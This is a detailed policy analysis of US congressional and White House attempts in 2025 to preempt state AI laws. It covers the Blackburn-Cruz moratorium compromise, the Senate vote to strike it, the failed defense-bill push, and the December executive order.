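| Institute for Family Studies, June 18 | 763 people who voted in 2024 | Support or oppose legislation to "block states from regulating A.I. for ten years" | 55% oppose, 18% support, 27% unsure |
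| TechNet, November 22–24 | 1,978 registered voters | Same choice as in June | 71% single policy, 29% states |
| Institute for Family Studies, November | American voters | Support or oppose adding a block on state AI regulation to a military spending bill | 57% oppose, 19% support |
| Demand Progress, November 24–25 | 2,257 likely voters | Should states be allowed to make their own AI laws? | 52% yes, 35% no |
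| Demand Progress, same survey | 1,529 respondents | A single national standard with no state additions, or a federal minimum that states can exceed | 34% single standard, 53% federal minimum |

Support for a single national policy depended heavily on how the question was worded. TechNet and Demand Progress surveyed voters within days of each other in November, yet 71 percent chose a single national policy in TechNet's poll and 34 percent in Demand Progress's. TechNet offered only two options, a national policy or 50 separate ones, with no "don't know". Demand Progress let people choose federal and state rules together, and most did. The samples also differed, but probably not enough to explain a 37-point gap.

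TechNet's own results suggest that many people who chose a national policy did not mean to rule out state laws. In both of its surveys, 70 percent agreed that national standards would be crucial for compliance and could "still allow states to address concerns related to their own residents". Arguments changed people's answers much less than the options they were offered did. When TechNet repeated its main question after giving respondents a series of statements that mostly favored a national standard, support for a single policy rose by only five percentage points in June and four in November.

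Opponents' polls also contained leading questions. Common Sense Media reported that 81 percent agreed with a statement that AI is exciting but risky, which few people would dispute, and that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade". The Institute for Family Studies asked a plainer question, though it left out the supporters' argument about conflicting state laws. Its question was also much closer to the House ban than TechNet's, because the ban came with no national policy. Its poll is therefore the better guide to opinion on the moratorium, although more than a quarter of respondents were unsure.

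Republican voters were less divided over the moratorium than the party's politicians. Republican voters opposed it by 50 to 31 percent in Common Sense Media's poll, and Trump voters opposed it by more than 20 points in the Institute for Family Studies' June survey. Republicans were more evenly split over preemption that came with federal rules. In Demand Progress' survey, 46 percent of them preferred a single national standard and 38 percent a federal minimum. But when the next question described a federal standard with transparency requirements for major AI companies, 44 percent said states should still be able to add their own rules, and 40 percent said they should not.

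## The five-year compromise and the 99 to 1 vote

Senator Marsha Blackburn had planned to offer an amendment deleting the moratorium from the budget bill. Axios (2025) reported that she gave up that plan on Sunday, June 29, 2025, in exchange for changes to the text. Her switch left the moratorium's most vocal opponents one vote short of a majority. By Monday night she had returned to her original plan. Senator Ted Cruz, who had spent June defending the moratorium, voted to remove it before dawn on Tuesday.

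### What Blackburn and Cruz agreed

The compromise became amendment 2602, which the Congressional Record (2025) prints in full. It cut the pause from ten years to five, starting when the budget bill became law, so the pause would have ended in mid-2030. The pause would have applied only to states that took a share of the new $500 million in BEAD money.

Blackburn also won a longer list of exempted laws. Cruz's earlier versions had exempted generally applicable laws, such as the common law (the rules that judges develop case by case). The compromise added laws on unfair or deceptive practices, child online safety, child sexual abuse material, rights of publicity, and "protection of a person's name, image, voice, or likeness". A right of publicity lets people control the commercial use of their identity. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which Blackburn wanted to protect, extends that right to a person's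 voice.

The new text also settled how the exceptions fitted together, which the House ban had left open. To qualify for an exception, a law now had to pass the fee test and either mainly help AI or impose no special requirement on it. A consumer fraud statute, for example, no longer had to promote AI to qualify.

Blackburn welcomed the deal, saying Cruz had agreed to exempt state laws that "protect kids, creators, and other vulnerable individuals". She also said she looked forward to working with him on the Kids Online Safety Act, her bill to protect minors on the internet. According to Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*, which cites Politico, she agreed partly because she thought the deal would make Cruz more likely to advance that bill.

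The Hill's *GOP senators reach deal on AI regulation ban* reported that two other Republican senators, Josh Hawley of Missouri and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin, had objected to the provision, and that it was unclear whether the changes met their concerns.

### The burden clause and the ELVIS Act

Under the exemption, a generally applicable law would stay enforceable only if it could address AI "without undue or disproportionate burden" on AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. In an analysis for the Institute for Law & AI, published at 9:55 on Sunday night, Bullock and Arnold argued that this condition probably defeated the exemptions Blackburn had negotiated. They used the ELVIS Act as their test case.

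The act forbids the commercial use of a person's voice without permission. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) noted that this ban is not limited to AI. The act's definition of a voice includes any sound readily identifiable as a particular person, real or simulated, so the law might even reach cover bands, according to Dickinson Wright's *Suspicious Minds*. The act also makes people liable for distributing an algorithm, software or other technology whose main purpose is to produce a particular person's photograph, voice or likeness, if they know that the person has not authorized it. Davis Wright Tremaine described this provision as "squarely targeted" at those responsible for AI models and platforms.

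The exemption's wording left it unclear whether the burden condition applied to the ELVIS Act. It covered a generally applicable law, "such as" one on the listed subjects, "or a body of common law, that may address" AI without undue burden. If the words after the last comma describe only the common law, a voice protection law like the ELVIS Act is exempt whatever burden it places on AI. If they describe everything before them, the law must also meet the burden condition.

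Suppose a landlord's rule has the same structure and allows "a pet, such as a cat, a dog, or a parrot, that does not bite". Because of the comma after "parrot", the condition "that does not bite" applies to cats and dogs as well. Without that comma, a tenant could argue that it applies only to parrots.

Bullock and Arnold acknowledged that courts struggle with qualifiers at the end of a list, but thought the comma "strongly suggests" that the condition covered the whole list. They also argued from common sense that the common law is general by nature and unlikely to burden AI disproportionately, so a condition that applied only to the common law would have little effect. The sentence's closing reference to the purposes of "the law or regulation" also supports their reading, because that phrase describes a statute better than a body of court decisions. Senator Maria Cantwell's office, which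 opposed the deal, left out the comma when it quoted the clause the next day, slightly weakening its own case.

The ELVIS Act would then have had to pass the burden test. Bullock and Arnold thought it would probably fail, because it almost exclusively targets AI systems and their outputs, and AI companies would bear nearly all of its effects. Their argument is convincing for the part on tools. A company that sells voice-cloning software could argue that Tennessee had created a liability that hardly anyone outside the AI industry would face.

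Tennessee could have responded that judges should weigh the burden against the harm the law prevents, because the clause also mentioned the law's "broader underlying purposes". If AI tools do most of the unauthorized copying, a law against copying will naturally affect them most. The liability is also fairly narrow, because the text of the act in LegiScan's *Tennessee 2023 HB2091 Chaptered* requires both a particular, identifiable victim and knowledge that the person had not given permission. But the clause said "undue or disproportionate", so Tennessee would have needed to show that the burden was neither, and a good reason for the law might have shown only that it wasn't undue.

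The part on voices had a better chance of surviving, since it applies equally to a human impersonator. A court could therefore have left that part in force and blocked the part on cloning tools. A singer could then still have sued whoever released a fake song in her voice, but she could not have sued the company that supplied the cloning tool until 2030. That would have removed much of what the 2024 act added, though less than Bullock and Arnold predicted. Tennessee could have avoided the problem by refusing the new broadband money.

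Bullock and Arnold expected lawsuits even if courts eventually read the clause differently, because AI companies could probably enforce the pause themselves. They also thought the clause might catch general laws that the earlier Senate text had exempted, such as those on facial recognition and data protection. According to Andrews in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*, the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, suggested that such litigation could create a different kind of patchwork. Courts in different states could easily have disagreed about how much burden was too much.

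### R Street's defense of the text

The R Street Institute, which had supported a moratorium from the start, thought critics were exaggerating the problem. Its paper *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* argues that the new list "clarifies what was already true", since the moratorium had always exempted generally applicable laws, including civil rights laws, product recalls and court-made remedies. Blackburn had simply obtained specific mentions of the laws she cared about most.

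R Street also expected any abuse to come from state and local governments, which it predicted would "contort" the exception for general laws to regulate AI under another name. Cruz had good reason to want a limit such as the burden clause. If the text had exempted every child safety law without conditions, a state could have put almost any rule for chatbots or recommendation algorithms into a child safety bill.

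But R Street's article never explains what the burden clause would do. If the compromise only restated the existing exemption, the clause would be redundant, and courts generally try to give every phrase in a statute some effect. If the clause was meant to stop states from disguising AI rules as child safety laws, judges would have had to separate the disguised laws from the genuine ones, and the ELVIS Act's provision on tools looks a lot like an AI rule. R Street was right that the list made it clearer which subjects Congress wanted to protect, but Bullock and Arnold have the better argument about whether the laws would survive.

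R Street still wanted the deal to pass, calling even a five-year pause "a good start". It also saw a broader problem with negotiating exemptions one at a time, because each one encourages other groups to ask for their own. Something like this happened on Monday, although most of the groups that objected wanted the whole provision removed.

### The objections of June 30

Opponents had a detailed legal critique of the text within hours of its release. According to Transformer, advocacy groups picked up the Institute for Law & AI's analysis on Monday and took it to the Senate leadership. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill*, published the same day, quotes the analysis along with statements from about two dozen organizations.

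A coalition of more than 130 groups made the argument most directly, writing that many of the laws on Blackburn's list were recent responses to problems that algorithms had created, and so "they burden AI systems by design". Public Citizen, a consumer group, called the new text a "Trojan horse". The AFL-CIO considered it worse than the ten-year version in one respect, because even long-standing common law would now have to pass the burden test. It probably overstated this danger, since negligence and fraud rules apply to everyone, but it read the grammar the same way Bullock and Arnold did.

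Some of the criticism came from the people Blackburn had meant to help. Songwriters of North America said the compromise remained "far too tech industry-friendly" at the expense of creators. Common Sense Media complained that the senators had written the child safety language without consulting it.

Cantwell published her own list of laws and lawsuits at risk in Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing to Protect*. She called the provision "Section 230 on steroids", after the federal law that shields online platforms from most liability for what their users post. Her examples vary in quality:

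- **Lawsuits against social media companies.** Dozens of state attorneys general were suing Meta, alleging that it designed its platforms to maximize teenagers' screen time. If social media feeds count as automated decision systems, Meta could have argued that applying consumer protection law to them was an undue burden. This is Cantwell's strongest example, because it involves ordinary laws that the earlier Senate text more clearly exempted.
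- **Bans on rent-setting software.** Colorado, San Francisco, Philadelphia and Minneapolis prohibit landlords from using algorithms to set rents. These laws single out software that recommends prices, so they would have had trouble qualifying as generally applicable under any of the Senate texts.
- **Robocall laws.** Arkansas has restricted automatic dialing for telemarketing since 1981. Cantwell's office argued that such dialers count as AI because they place calls without a human. That seems doubtful, since a machine working through a list of phone numbers makes no prediction or recommendation.

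Cantwell and the coalition also said states would have to prove their laws placed no undue burden on AI. The amendment did not say which side had to prove this, so a court would have had to decide, and a state that guessed wrong could have lost a case it expected to win.

### Blackburn's withdrawal

Blackburn was also hearing from the right. Steve Bannon said on his podcast that he had called her about removing the moratorium (Perrigo and Chow, 2025, *Senators Reject 10-Year Ban on State-Level AI Regulation*). On the same program, he and the activist Mike Davis described the burden clause as a "semi-truck sized" loophole.

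Blackburn had withdrawn from the deal by late Monday, less than 24 hours after reaching it. In a statement to Axios, she thanked Cruz for his efforts but said the language was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most". She warned that it could let large technology companies go on exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives". When Axios asked whether the senators were negotiating further changes, her spokesperson said she now supported removing the whole provision.

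Her complaint about the language matches the legal criticism, although she did not mention the burden clause by name. The effect of the phone calls is harder to judge, because the lawyers, the songwriters and the child safety groups all gave her the same advice on the same day.

Blackburn did not reject preemption in principle. In her statement, she said Congress should not block state laws "until" it had passed federal ones, and she described the Kids Online Safety Act as "federally preemptive legislation". A week later, she wrote in *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win* (Blackburn, 2025) that states can respond quickly to a new problem and Congress can then adopt the best of their approaches as a national standard. She cited the ELVIS Act again, along with a North Dakota law against using AI-powered robots and drones to stalk or harass people.

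### The amendment to delete the section

On Monday, Cantwell and Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts had already filed an amendment to delete the moratorium. Blackburn then introduced her own version with Cantwell, number 2814, whose entire text was "Strike section 40012". Markey and Susan Collins of Maine co-sponsored it, and the Congressional Record (2025) shows that Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota, Andy Kim of New Jersey and Lisa Murkowski of Alaska also signed on. Communications Daily's *Senate Sends Reconciliation Package Back to House With 800 MHz Pipeline* noted that the amendment would also eliminate the $500 million.

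Murkowski's sponsorship mattered because she was a Republican outside the original group of four. Blackburn and Collins were also sponsors, and Hawley and Rand Paul of Kentucky already opposed the moratorium, so the amendment was likely to get five Republican votes. If the Democrats stayed united, it would pass with at least 52 votes.

Cruz later told the Senate that the compromise "would have passed easily" if Blackburn had kept to it, but that is doubtful. Collins, Hawley and Paul had all opposed the moratorium. With every Democrat also opposed, losing either Murkowski or Johnson as well would have defeated him. Some of these senators might have voted for the compromise because it halved the length of the pause, but they could still have voted to delete the section afterwards. But Jim Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, said that "just hours earlier it looked like the moratorium might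 have survived" (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*).

### The vote on July 1

The moratorium came up after 4 a.m. on Tuesday, during a 27-hour vote-a-rama. The official record dates the debate June 30 because the Senate had not adjourned since Monday morning. Majority Leader John Thune read out a list of remaining amendments that still included both the Blackburn-Cruz text and Blackburn's amendment to delete the section.

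Cruz spoke first. "In this body, your word is your currency," he said, and complained that "the other side" had backed out a couple of hours earlier. He blamed the collapse on outside interests, including China, California Governor Gavin Newsom, Los Angeles Mayor Karen Bass, the teachers' union leader Randi Weingarten and "radical leftwing groups". Brown and O'Brien noted that he did not mention the Republican governors, attorneys general and state legislators who had also opposed the moratorium. He also did not respond to the criticism of the burden clause.

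He then withdrew the compromise and suggested that the Senate adopt Blackburn's amendment by voice vote, because "many of my colleagues would prefer not to vote on this matter". In a voice vote, senators call out yes or no together, and the record doesn't show how each one voted. Earlier that night, the Senate had used a voice vote to approve an amendment on unemployment benefits for people with million-dollar incomes.

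Blackburn agreed that there had been "problems with the language" and regretted that the two of them had not found a compromise. She spent most of her short speech on Congress, which she said had passed neither an online privacy law nor the NO FAKES Act, a bill against unauthorized digital copies of people, while the states had acted to protect children and entertainers. She then asked for a recorded vote.

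The amendment passed 99 to 1. Because Cruz had withdrawn the five-year text, it deleted the older ten-year version. Cruz, who had already proposed adopting the amendment, voted for it. So did Thune and Mike Rounds of South Dakota, who had publicly supported the moratorium. By then, voting to keep the provision could not have saved it, so the tally does not measure how many senators opposed the moratorium itself. *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, published by Transformer, quotes one account that "everyone sort of realised that the votes weren't there."

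Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote against the amendment. He did not speak on it, and his reasons remain unclear. Perrigo and Chow quote an unnamed person with knowledge of the matter who said the vote may have been a mistake. That is plausible given the hour, but the anonymous remark is the only evidence for it. Tillis opposed the budget bill as a whole, but that doesn't explain why he would want to keep the moratorium in it. He may also have supported the moratorium.

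### Reactions and final passage

Cantwell said the vote would let Congress work on "a new federal framework" that protected consumers. Arkansas Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders, who had organized the Republican governors' letter, called it "a monumental win" for the governors and credited Blackburn. Axios (2025) reported that industry groups again objected to a patchwork of state laws. Michael Petricone of the Consumer Technology Association said startups now faced "an impossible environment for innovation", and Doug Kelly of the American Edge Project said China would benefit.

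The House could still have tried to restore the moratorium, so advocacy groups began calling House Republicans the same day. Any change would have sent the bill back to the Senate days before Trump's July 4 deadline. Inside Privacy reported that the Senate passed the bill later on Tuesday by 51 to 50, with Vance breaking the tie, and that the House accepted the Senate's version on July 3 by 218 to 214. Representative Brett Guthrie, whose committee had written the House ban, said, "We're still gonna work it, and hopefully we're gonna have to have state preemption ..."

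## The second attempt, through the defense bill

House Republican leaders took about four months to find another bill to which they might attach preemption. In the meantime, the White House, Senator Ted Cruz and a House Republican each published a new version of the idea.

### Three proposals from July to September

President Trump's AI Action Plan, a list of policy recommendations released on July 23, 2025, again proposed using federal money to influence the states. According to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Action Plan Proposes Defunding States With Regulations* (2025), it recommended keeping AI-related federal funding away from states "with burdensome AI regulations that waste these funds". Construction Dive reported that the plan also opposed federal interference with states' rights to pass "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation". The plan gave no test for distinguishing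 burdensome laws from prudent ones.

Under the policy, federal agencies would consider a state's regulatory climate when allocating AI-related money, according to Baker Botts' *President Releases America's AI Action Plan*. Agencies could do this without a new vote in Congress, at least where existing law gave them discretion over a grant. But a state willing to lose the money could keep enforcing its AI laws.

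Cruz published a legislative framework on September 10. One of its five "pillars" was to prevent a patchwork of burdensome AI regulation, according to R Street Institute's *The Cruz AI Policy Framework & SANDBOX Act*. The bill he introduced with it, the SANDBOX Act, dealt only with federal rules. AI developers could apply for waivers from those rules while they tested products or offered them temporarily, according to *US Senator Ted Cruz Proposes SANDBOX Act to Waive Federal Regulations* (Hendrix and Lennett, 2025), which describes the 41-page bill. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy would coordinate the requests with the agencies responsible for each rule, and Congress would receive regular reports on how often agencies granted them. A company selling hiring software could have asked for relief from a federal regulation but would still have had to follow Colorado's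 AI Act.

Alvarez pointed out that Cruz had also pledged to bring back the moratorium. If Congress had passed both measures, a company could have obtained a waiver from federal rules while states could not enforce theirs.

Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican, introduced the closest successor to the House ban on September 16. His bill, the *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act* (H.R. 5388, 2025), would have barred states and localities for five years from enforcing laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. It repeats the House ban's central prohibition and definitions almost word for word, so it would have been about as broad, covering existing laws as well as new ones.

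Baumgartner's bill, H.R. 5388, would have lasted half as long as the House ban. It would also have let states set requirements for AI that they bought or used themselves, as long as these did not amount to regulating private companies. New Hampshire could probably have kept its limits on state agencies' use of AI, which the House ban had put in doubt. The bill also expressly protected generally applicable criminal laws.

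But Baumgartner kept the exceptions that had caused confusion in May, so it was still unclear whether the bill would preempt an ordinary consumer fraud statute. The bill's policy section called for preemption to be "clear in scope to avoid ambiguity and unnecessary litigation".

H.R. 5388 contained no federal rules for AI companies either. Within 30 days, the president had to send Congress an action plan that would identify conflicting state laws and recommend any changes to the moratorium, such as extending it. The bill set no deadline for a national standard.

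### Scalise, Trump and the defense bill

On November 17, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise told Punchbowl News that Republican leaders were considering using the defense bill to block state AI laws. "We're still looking at trying to do that," he said. Tech Oversight Project's *ALERT* (2025) reprinted part of Punchbowl's article.

Few other bills were likely to pass before the end of the year. Adam Kovacevich, head of the technology lobby group Chamber of Progress, called the defense bill "the last train leaving the station in 2025" in Bloomberg Government's *Year-End Defense Bill Lures Lobbyists Looking to Hitch a Ride* (2025). But the House and Senate had already passed their own versions, and neither contained preemption, as MacKenzie noted in *Last-Minute AI Law Preemption May Sneak into the NDAA*. Negotiators were now merging the two, so supporters would have to get preemption into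 the merged text or add it by amendment on the floor.

Trump endorsed the effort the next day in a social media post that demanded "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes" and accused some states of trying to produce "Woke AI". He also promised an approach that "protects children AND prevents censorship", according to Washington Examiner's *Trump bemoans ‘woke AI’ in urging ‘one federal standard’ for technology* (2025). He told Congress to "Put it in the NDAA, or pass a separate Bill", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025). During the summer, Trump's support had come only through Cruz. In *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam*, Duball thought that Trump's open advocacy could persuade some Republicans who had opposed the earlier effort.

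Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025) reported that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, led the lobbying with Scalise. The White House had also drafted an executive order against state AI laws, but House leaders reportedly asked it to wait while they tried to use the defense bill, according to The Hill (2025).

### What the proposal would have done

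Nobody published the text. On December 4, after Republican leaders had given up, Broadband Breakfast still wrote that it was unclear what the provision would have said. The only public record of its content is a set of news reports, which disagree:

- On November 20, Bloomberg Government reported that the provision would preempt "some state laws" and that its backers wanted to head off new rules in New York and California.
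- Cruz and Scalise had circulated language that would override state AI regulation, according to an Axios report cited by Adams (2025), in *Congress Could Slip a Major AI Regulation Change Into the NDAA*.
- Some of the proposals in circulation would have replaced state rules with a narrow set of federal standards, according to a Bloomberg story carried by Insurance Journal (2025).
- Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* describes a proposal to override most state AI laws without adding any federal framework.

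These reports may describe different drafts. Senate Majority Leader John Thune said on December 2 that the White House was still working with lawmakers on something "that works but preserves states' rights", so the language was probably changing until the end. The block's intended length is also uncertain. Belanger (2025) wrote in *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* that it would have lasted a decade, but no published text confirms this, and both the Blackburn-Cruz text and H.R. 5388 had specified five years.

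There is little evidence of a firm offer on child safety. In his post, Trump promised to protect children but did not explain how. Particle.news' *AI Rulemaking Power Struggle Intensifies*, an automated summary of other outlets' coverage, mentions talks about a narrower approach that could leave state laws on child safety and transparency in place. Without the wording, opponents couldn't tell how much such an exemption would protect. They had reason to be wary, because in June the burden clause had threatened the laws that the Blackburn-Cruz text listed as exempt.

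In June 2026, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Senator Marsha Blackburn was negotiating a more specific trade with the White House, a package that would combine preemption with the Kids Online Safety Act, the NO FAKES Act and age verification requirements. There is no sign that Republican leaders offered that package in November 2025.

### Why supporters needed Democrats

In November, supporters had to add the moratorium to the defense bill, whereas in June it was already in the budget bill and opponents had needed a majority to remove it. Supporters would then need 60 votes in the Senate, including at least seven from Democrats or independents, plus another for each Republican who defected.

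The defense bill also gave Democrats leverage, because many of them usually vote for it and its managers were counting on their votes. Threatening to vote against Trump's budget bill over AI would have changed nothing, since Democrats opposed that bill anyway. Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii called the AI provision "a poison pill" on the night of Scalise's remarks and promised that "we will block it", as Lima-Strong (2025) reported in *It’s Back. Congress Gears Up for Year-End Fight Over Moratorium*. Three days later, Markey and Warren (2025) told fellow Senate Democrats that they had "direct control" over whether the moratorium became law, and asked them to oppose any defense bill that included it. In the House, the Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025) voted by a supermajority to oppose attaching preemption to the bill.

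Some moderate and Californian Democrats had told Punchbowl News that they were interested in a federal AI law that preempted state ones, but not in a blanket pause before a federal standard was in place. Several conservative Republicans felt the same way. A bill with real federal rules might therefore have won votes from both parties, although negotiating one in a few weeks would have been very hard.

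Republican leaders do not seem to have made much progress with the Democrats whose support they needed. On December 1, House Minority Leader Hakeem Jeffries said the proposal "hasn't been brought to the leadership level yet", according to S&P Global (2025). The House Armed Services Committee was planning to release the merged bill three days later. Lower-level talks may have taken place, but this was very late to begin negotiating with the party's leaders.

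### The consent of the committees

The senior members of the House and Senate armed services committees, who manage the merged defense bill, had their own reasons to refuse the AI language. Representative Mike Rogers of Alabama, the Republican who chairs the House committee, told Politico he would oppose it because unrelated measures normally go in only when "the four corners of the committees of jurisdiction agree to it", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *AI regulation ban eludes White House despite defense bill push*.

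The "four corners" are the top Republican and top Democrat on each chamber's committee responsible for the subject. For AI, those committees were presumably House Energy and Commerce and Senate Commerce, which had handled the moratorium that spring. Their Republican chairs, Brett Guthrie and Cruz, wanted preemption, but the senior Democrats did not. Senator Maria Cantwell had helped lead the effort to delete the moratorium, and Representative Frank Pallone of New Jersey said at a hearing on November 19 that Congress must let states protect their residents.

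The four-corners test is a custom, so party leaders could have overruled Rogers. They would also have had to deal with Senator Jack Reed of Rhode Island, the top Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, who called the language a giveaway to Big Tech. Reed expected the issue to reach the party leaders eventually. *Fight over state-level AI rules heats up in Congress* (Everett, 2025) reports that those leaders had limited reason to force the language through, since they were not willing to let a fight over AI keep the defense bill from passing.

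In June, by contrast, Cruz chaired the committee that wrote the Senate's AI provision and could add it to the bill without Democrats' consent.

### Opposition in the autumn

The summer coalition regrouped within days. On November 19, Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws within the NDAA* (2025), a letter from advocacy groups, went to the party leaders in both chambers and the top members of both armed services committees.

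State officials followed during the week of Thanksgiving. On November 24, 280 state legislators asked Congress to leave preemption out of the defense bill, calling the states "laboratories of democracy", according to MLex's *280 US state lawmakers say Congress shouldn't preempt their AI laws* (2025). The number of legislators later passed 290, compared with 260 in June, according to MacKenzie's *290 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA*. Thirty-six attorneys general wrote to Congress the next day, four fewer than in May. They warned about AI-assisted scams, "delusional" chatbot outputs that endanger mental health, and AI tools "engaging children in highly inappropriate ways", according to JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025).

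In a December 3 letter published by the Office of Rep. Ross (2025), members of Congress argued that a broad moratorium would wipe out state and local efforts to protect women and girls from harassment and abuse involving AI.

Republican Governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas publicly opposed the new push. Sanders had organized the governors' letter in June, but her office sounded more cautious once Trump had publicly taken a side. When The Daily Signal asked about the provision in early December, the office neither endorsed nor rejected preemption. It said she supported "President Trump's leadership to unleash American AI dominance" and wanted to work with his administration to protect Americans.

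Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri remained opposed. In October he had called it "crazy" to override states that were protecting children from online exploitation and deepfake pornography, according to Roll Call's *Trump pledges executive action to counter state AI laws*. Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota had backed the moratorium in June because he thought local control was unworkable for AI. But during the defense bill talks he preferred to leave state laws alone at least until a national standard existed, and suggested that Congress could borrow some of the states' ideas. He kept that position after Trump's endorsement.

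Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had helped organize the summer campaign, also helped lead this one. Its executive director, Eric Gastfriend, warned that a "hastily-drafted preemption measure" could block laws protecting children, artists and workers. MacKenzie's *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA* reports that faith leaders, unions and whistleblowers also sent letters.

Supporters had a new estimate from the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, that a ten-year pause would save the federal government $600 billion between 2026 and 2035, S&P Global reported. The savings would come from cheaper government purchasing and from higher tax revenue during an AI-driven productivity boom. The figure depends on how large that boom would be and how much of it state laws would prevent, both of which are very uncertain. It also assumes a ten-year pause,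 which the defense bill proposal may not have contained.

### Election money

Both sides were also preparing for the 2026 midterm elections. Leading the Future, a political group backed by the AI industry, had more than $100 million and was starting a $10 million campaign for a single federal policy, according to Particle.news. One of its targets was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had sponsored a bill on the safety of advanced AI models and was running for Congress. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation and a former Democratic congressman, announced a rival effort, Public First, with the former Republican congressman Chris Stewart, and they hoped to raise $50 million.

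The industry side therefore had at least twice as much money, though its total was already committed and the other side's was only a goal. Campaign spending could make a legislator hesitate to sponsor an AI bill, but it could do much less to change the defense bill in two weeks, especially since the main obstacles were Democratic senators and committee leaders who had already taken a position.

### The concession and the final text

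By Tuesday, December 2, Republican leaders were publicly doubtful. Thune called the moratorium "controversial" and said both sides were "kind of dug in", according to the Washington Examiner's *Thune casts doubt on AI moratorium pushed by White House*. Rogers said the proposal had "lost its momentum" and lacked support.

Scalise conceded the same day that the defense bill "wasn't the best place for this to fit", but told reporters that Republicans were "still looking at other places", according to Broadband Breakfast.

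The House Armed Services Committee released the merged bill on Sunday night, December 7. It was more than 3,000 pages long and left out preemption, according to MeriTalk. Bloomberg Government's *Military Policy Bill Moves Closer to Passage* (2025) reported that negotiators had designed the $901 billion bill to "minimize hiccups" and reach Trump's desk quickly.

The bill did contain a good deal of AI policy. *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026) lists a ban on the Chinese company DeepSeek's models across the Defense Department, a committee of senior defense officials to prepare for much more capable AI, and limits on American investment in Chinese AI. Lawmakers had agreed on military AI and competition with China, but not on overriding state AI laws. On Monday, December 8, Trump announced that he would sign an executive order that week.

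## How the defeats led to the December executive order

The White House had drafted an executive order against state AI laws before the second attempt in Congress failed. The draft became public on November 19, 2025, two days after Representative Steve Scalise said Republican leaders were considering adding preemption to the defense bill. President Trump signed a revised version on December 11, nine days after Scalise gave up on that plan.

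### From the leaked draft to the signing

Axios saw the November draft and reported that it gave the attorney general 30 days to set up an "AI Litigation Task Force" to challenge state laws. The draft also put conditions on federal grants. House leaders reportedly asked the White House to wait while they worked on the defense bill, and Trump did not sign the order that month.

After Scalise's concession on December 2, three sources told Axios that the order was under consideration again, though it was unclear whether its text would be the same. On December 8, the day after the merged defense bill appeared without preemption, Trump wrote on social media that there must be "only One Rulebook" for AI and promised an order that week. A photograph in ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) shows Senator Ted Cruz, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Trump's AI adviser, David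 Sacks, standing beside him at the signing. All three had promoted the moratorium in June.

These dates and the order's wording suggest that it was a fallback. It directs the administration to act against state laws "until such a national standard exists", so the measures substitute for a law that Congress had not passed. *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026) also treats the order as Trump's next move after the two defeats.

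But officials wrote the draft order while Congress was still working on the defense bill, so the second defeat could not have prompted it. In July, three weeks after the Senate removed the moratorium, Trump's AI Action Plan had already recommended using grants against state AI laws.

The White House may also have hoped the draft would push Congress to act, but there is little evidence for this. If House leaders did ask for a delay, they probably thought signing the order would complicate their talks. The draft was also a weak threat, because the Democrats whose votes Republicans needed had more to fear from a statute than from an order that, in Axios's words, "would have far less teeth".

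Most likely, the July defeat led the White House to look for ways to act alone, and the December defeat determined when Trump signed the order. A moratorium enacted in July would have made most of it unnecessary. It is harder to know what Trump would have done if preemption had passed in the defense bill. He might have dropped the order or kept parts of it to help enforce the new law.

### The seven assignments

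The signed text, in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), commits the government to a "minimally burdensome national policy framework for AI". It then gives federal officials seven assignments:

- The attorney general had 30 days to create the AI Litigation Task Force, whose only job is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with this policy.
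- The Commerce Department had 90 days, until March 11, 2026, to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws. The list had to cover at least laws that require AI models to alter "truthful outputs" and laws that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the Constitution.
- NTIA, the Commerce agency that runs BEAD, had the same 90 days to issue a notice on the program's leftover money. States with laws on the Commerce list were to be ineligible for "non-deployment funds", meaning money for purposes other than building networks.
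- All agencies had to review their discretionary grants, the ones they have some freedom in awarding. They were to determine whether they could require a state to have no conflicting AI law, or to sign a binding agreement not to enforce such a law while it received the money.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had 90 days to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices preempts state laws that require changes to truthful outputs.
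- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had to start considering a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. Its 90 days would begin only when the Commerce Department published its list.
- Sacks and Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had to write a legislative recommendation for a federal framework that preempts state laws. They had no deadline.

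Without the Commerce list, NTIA cannot identify which states are ineligible for the leftover money, and the FCC's deadline never starts. The order's task force can still proceed, because it may challenge laws that are not on the list.

The order gives the Commerce Department little guidance on which state laws to list. It does not define AI, and it treats a law as "onerous" if the law conflicts with the order's one-sentence policy. The House ban had detailed definitions, though lawyers disagreed about how they applied.

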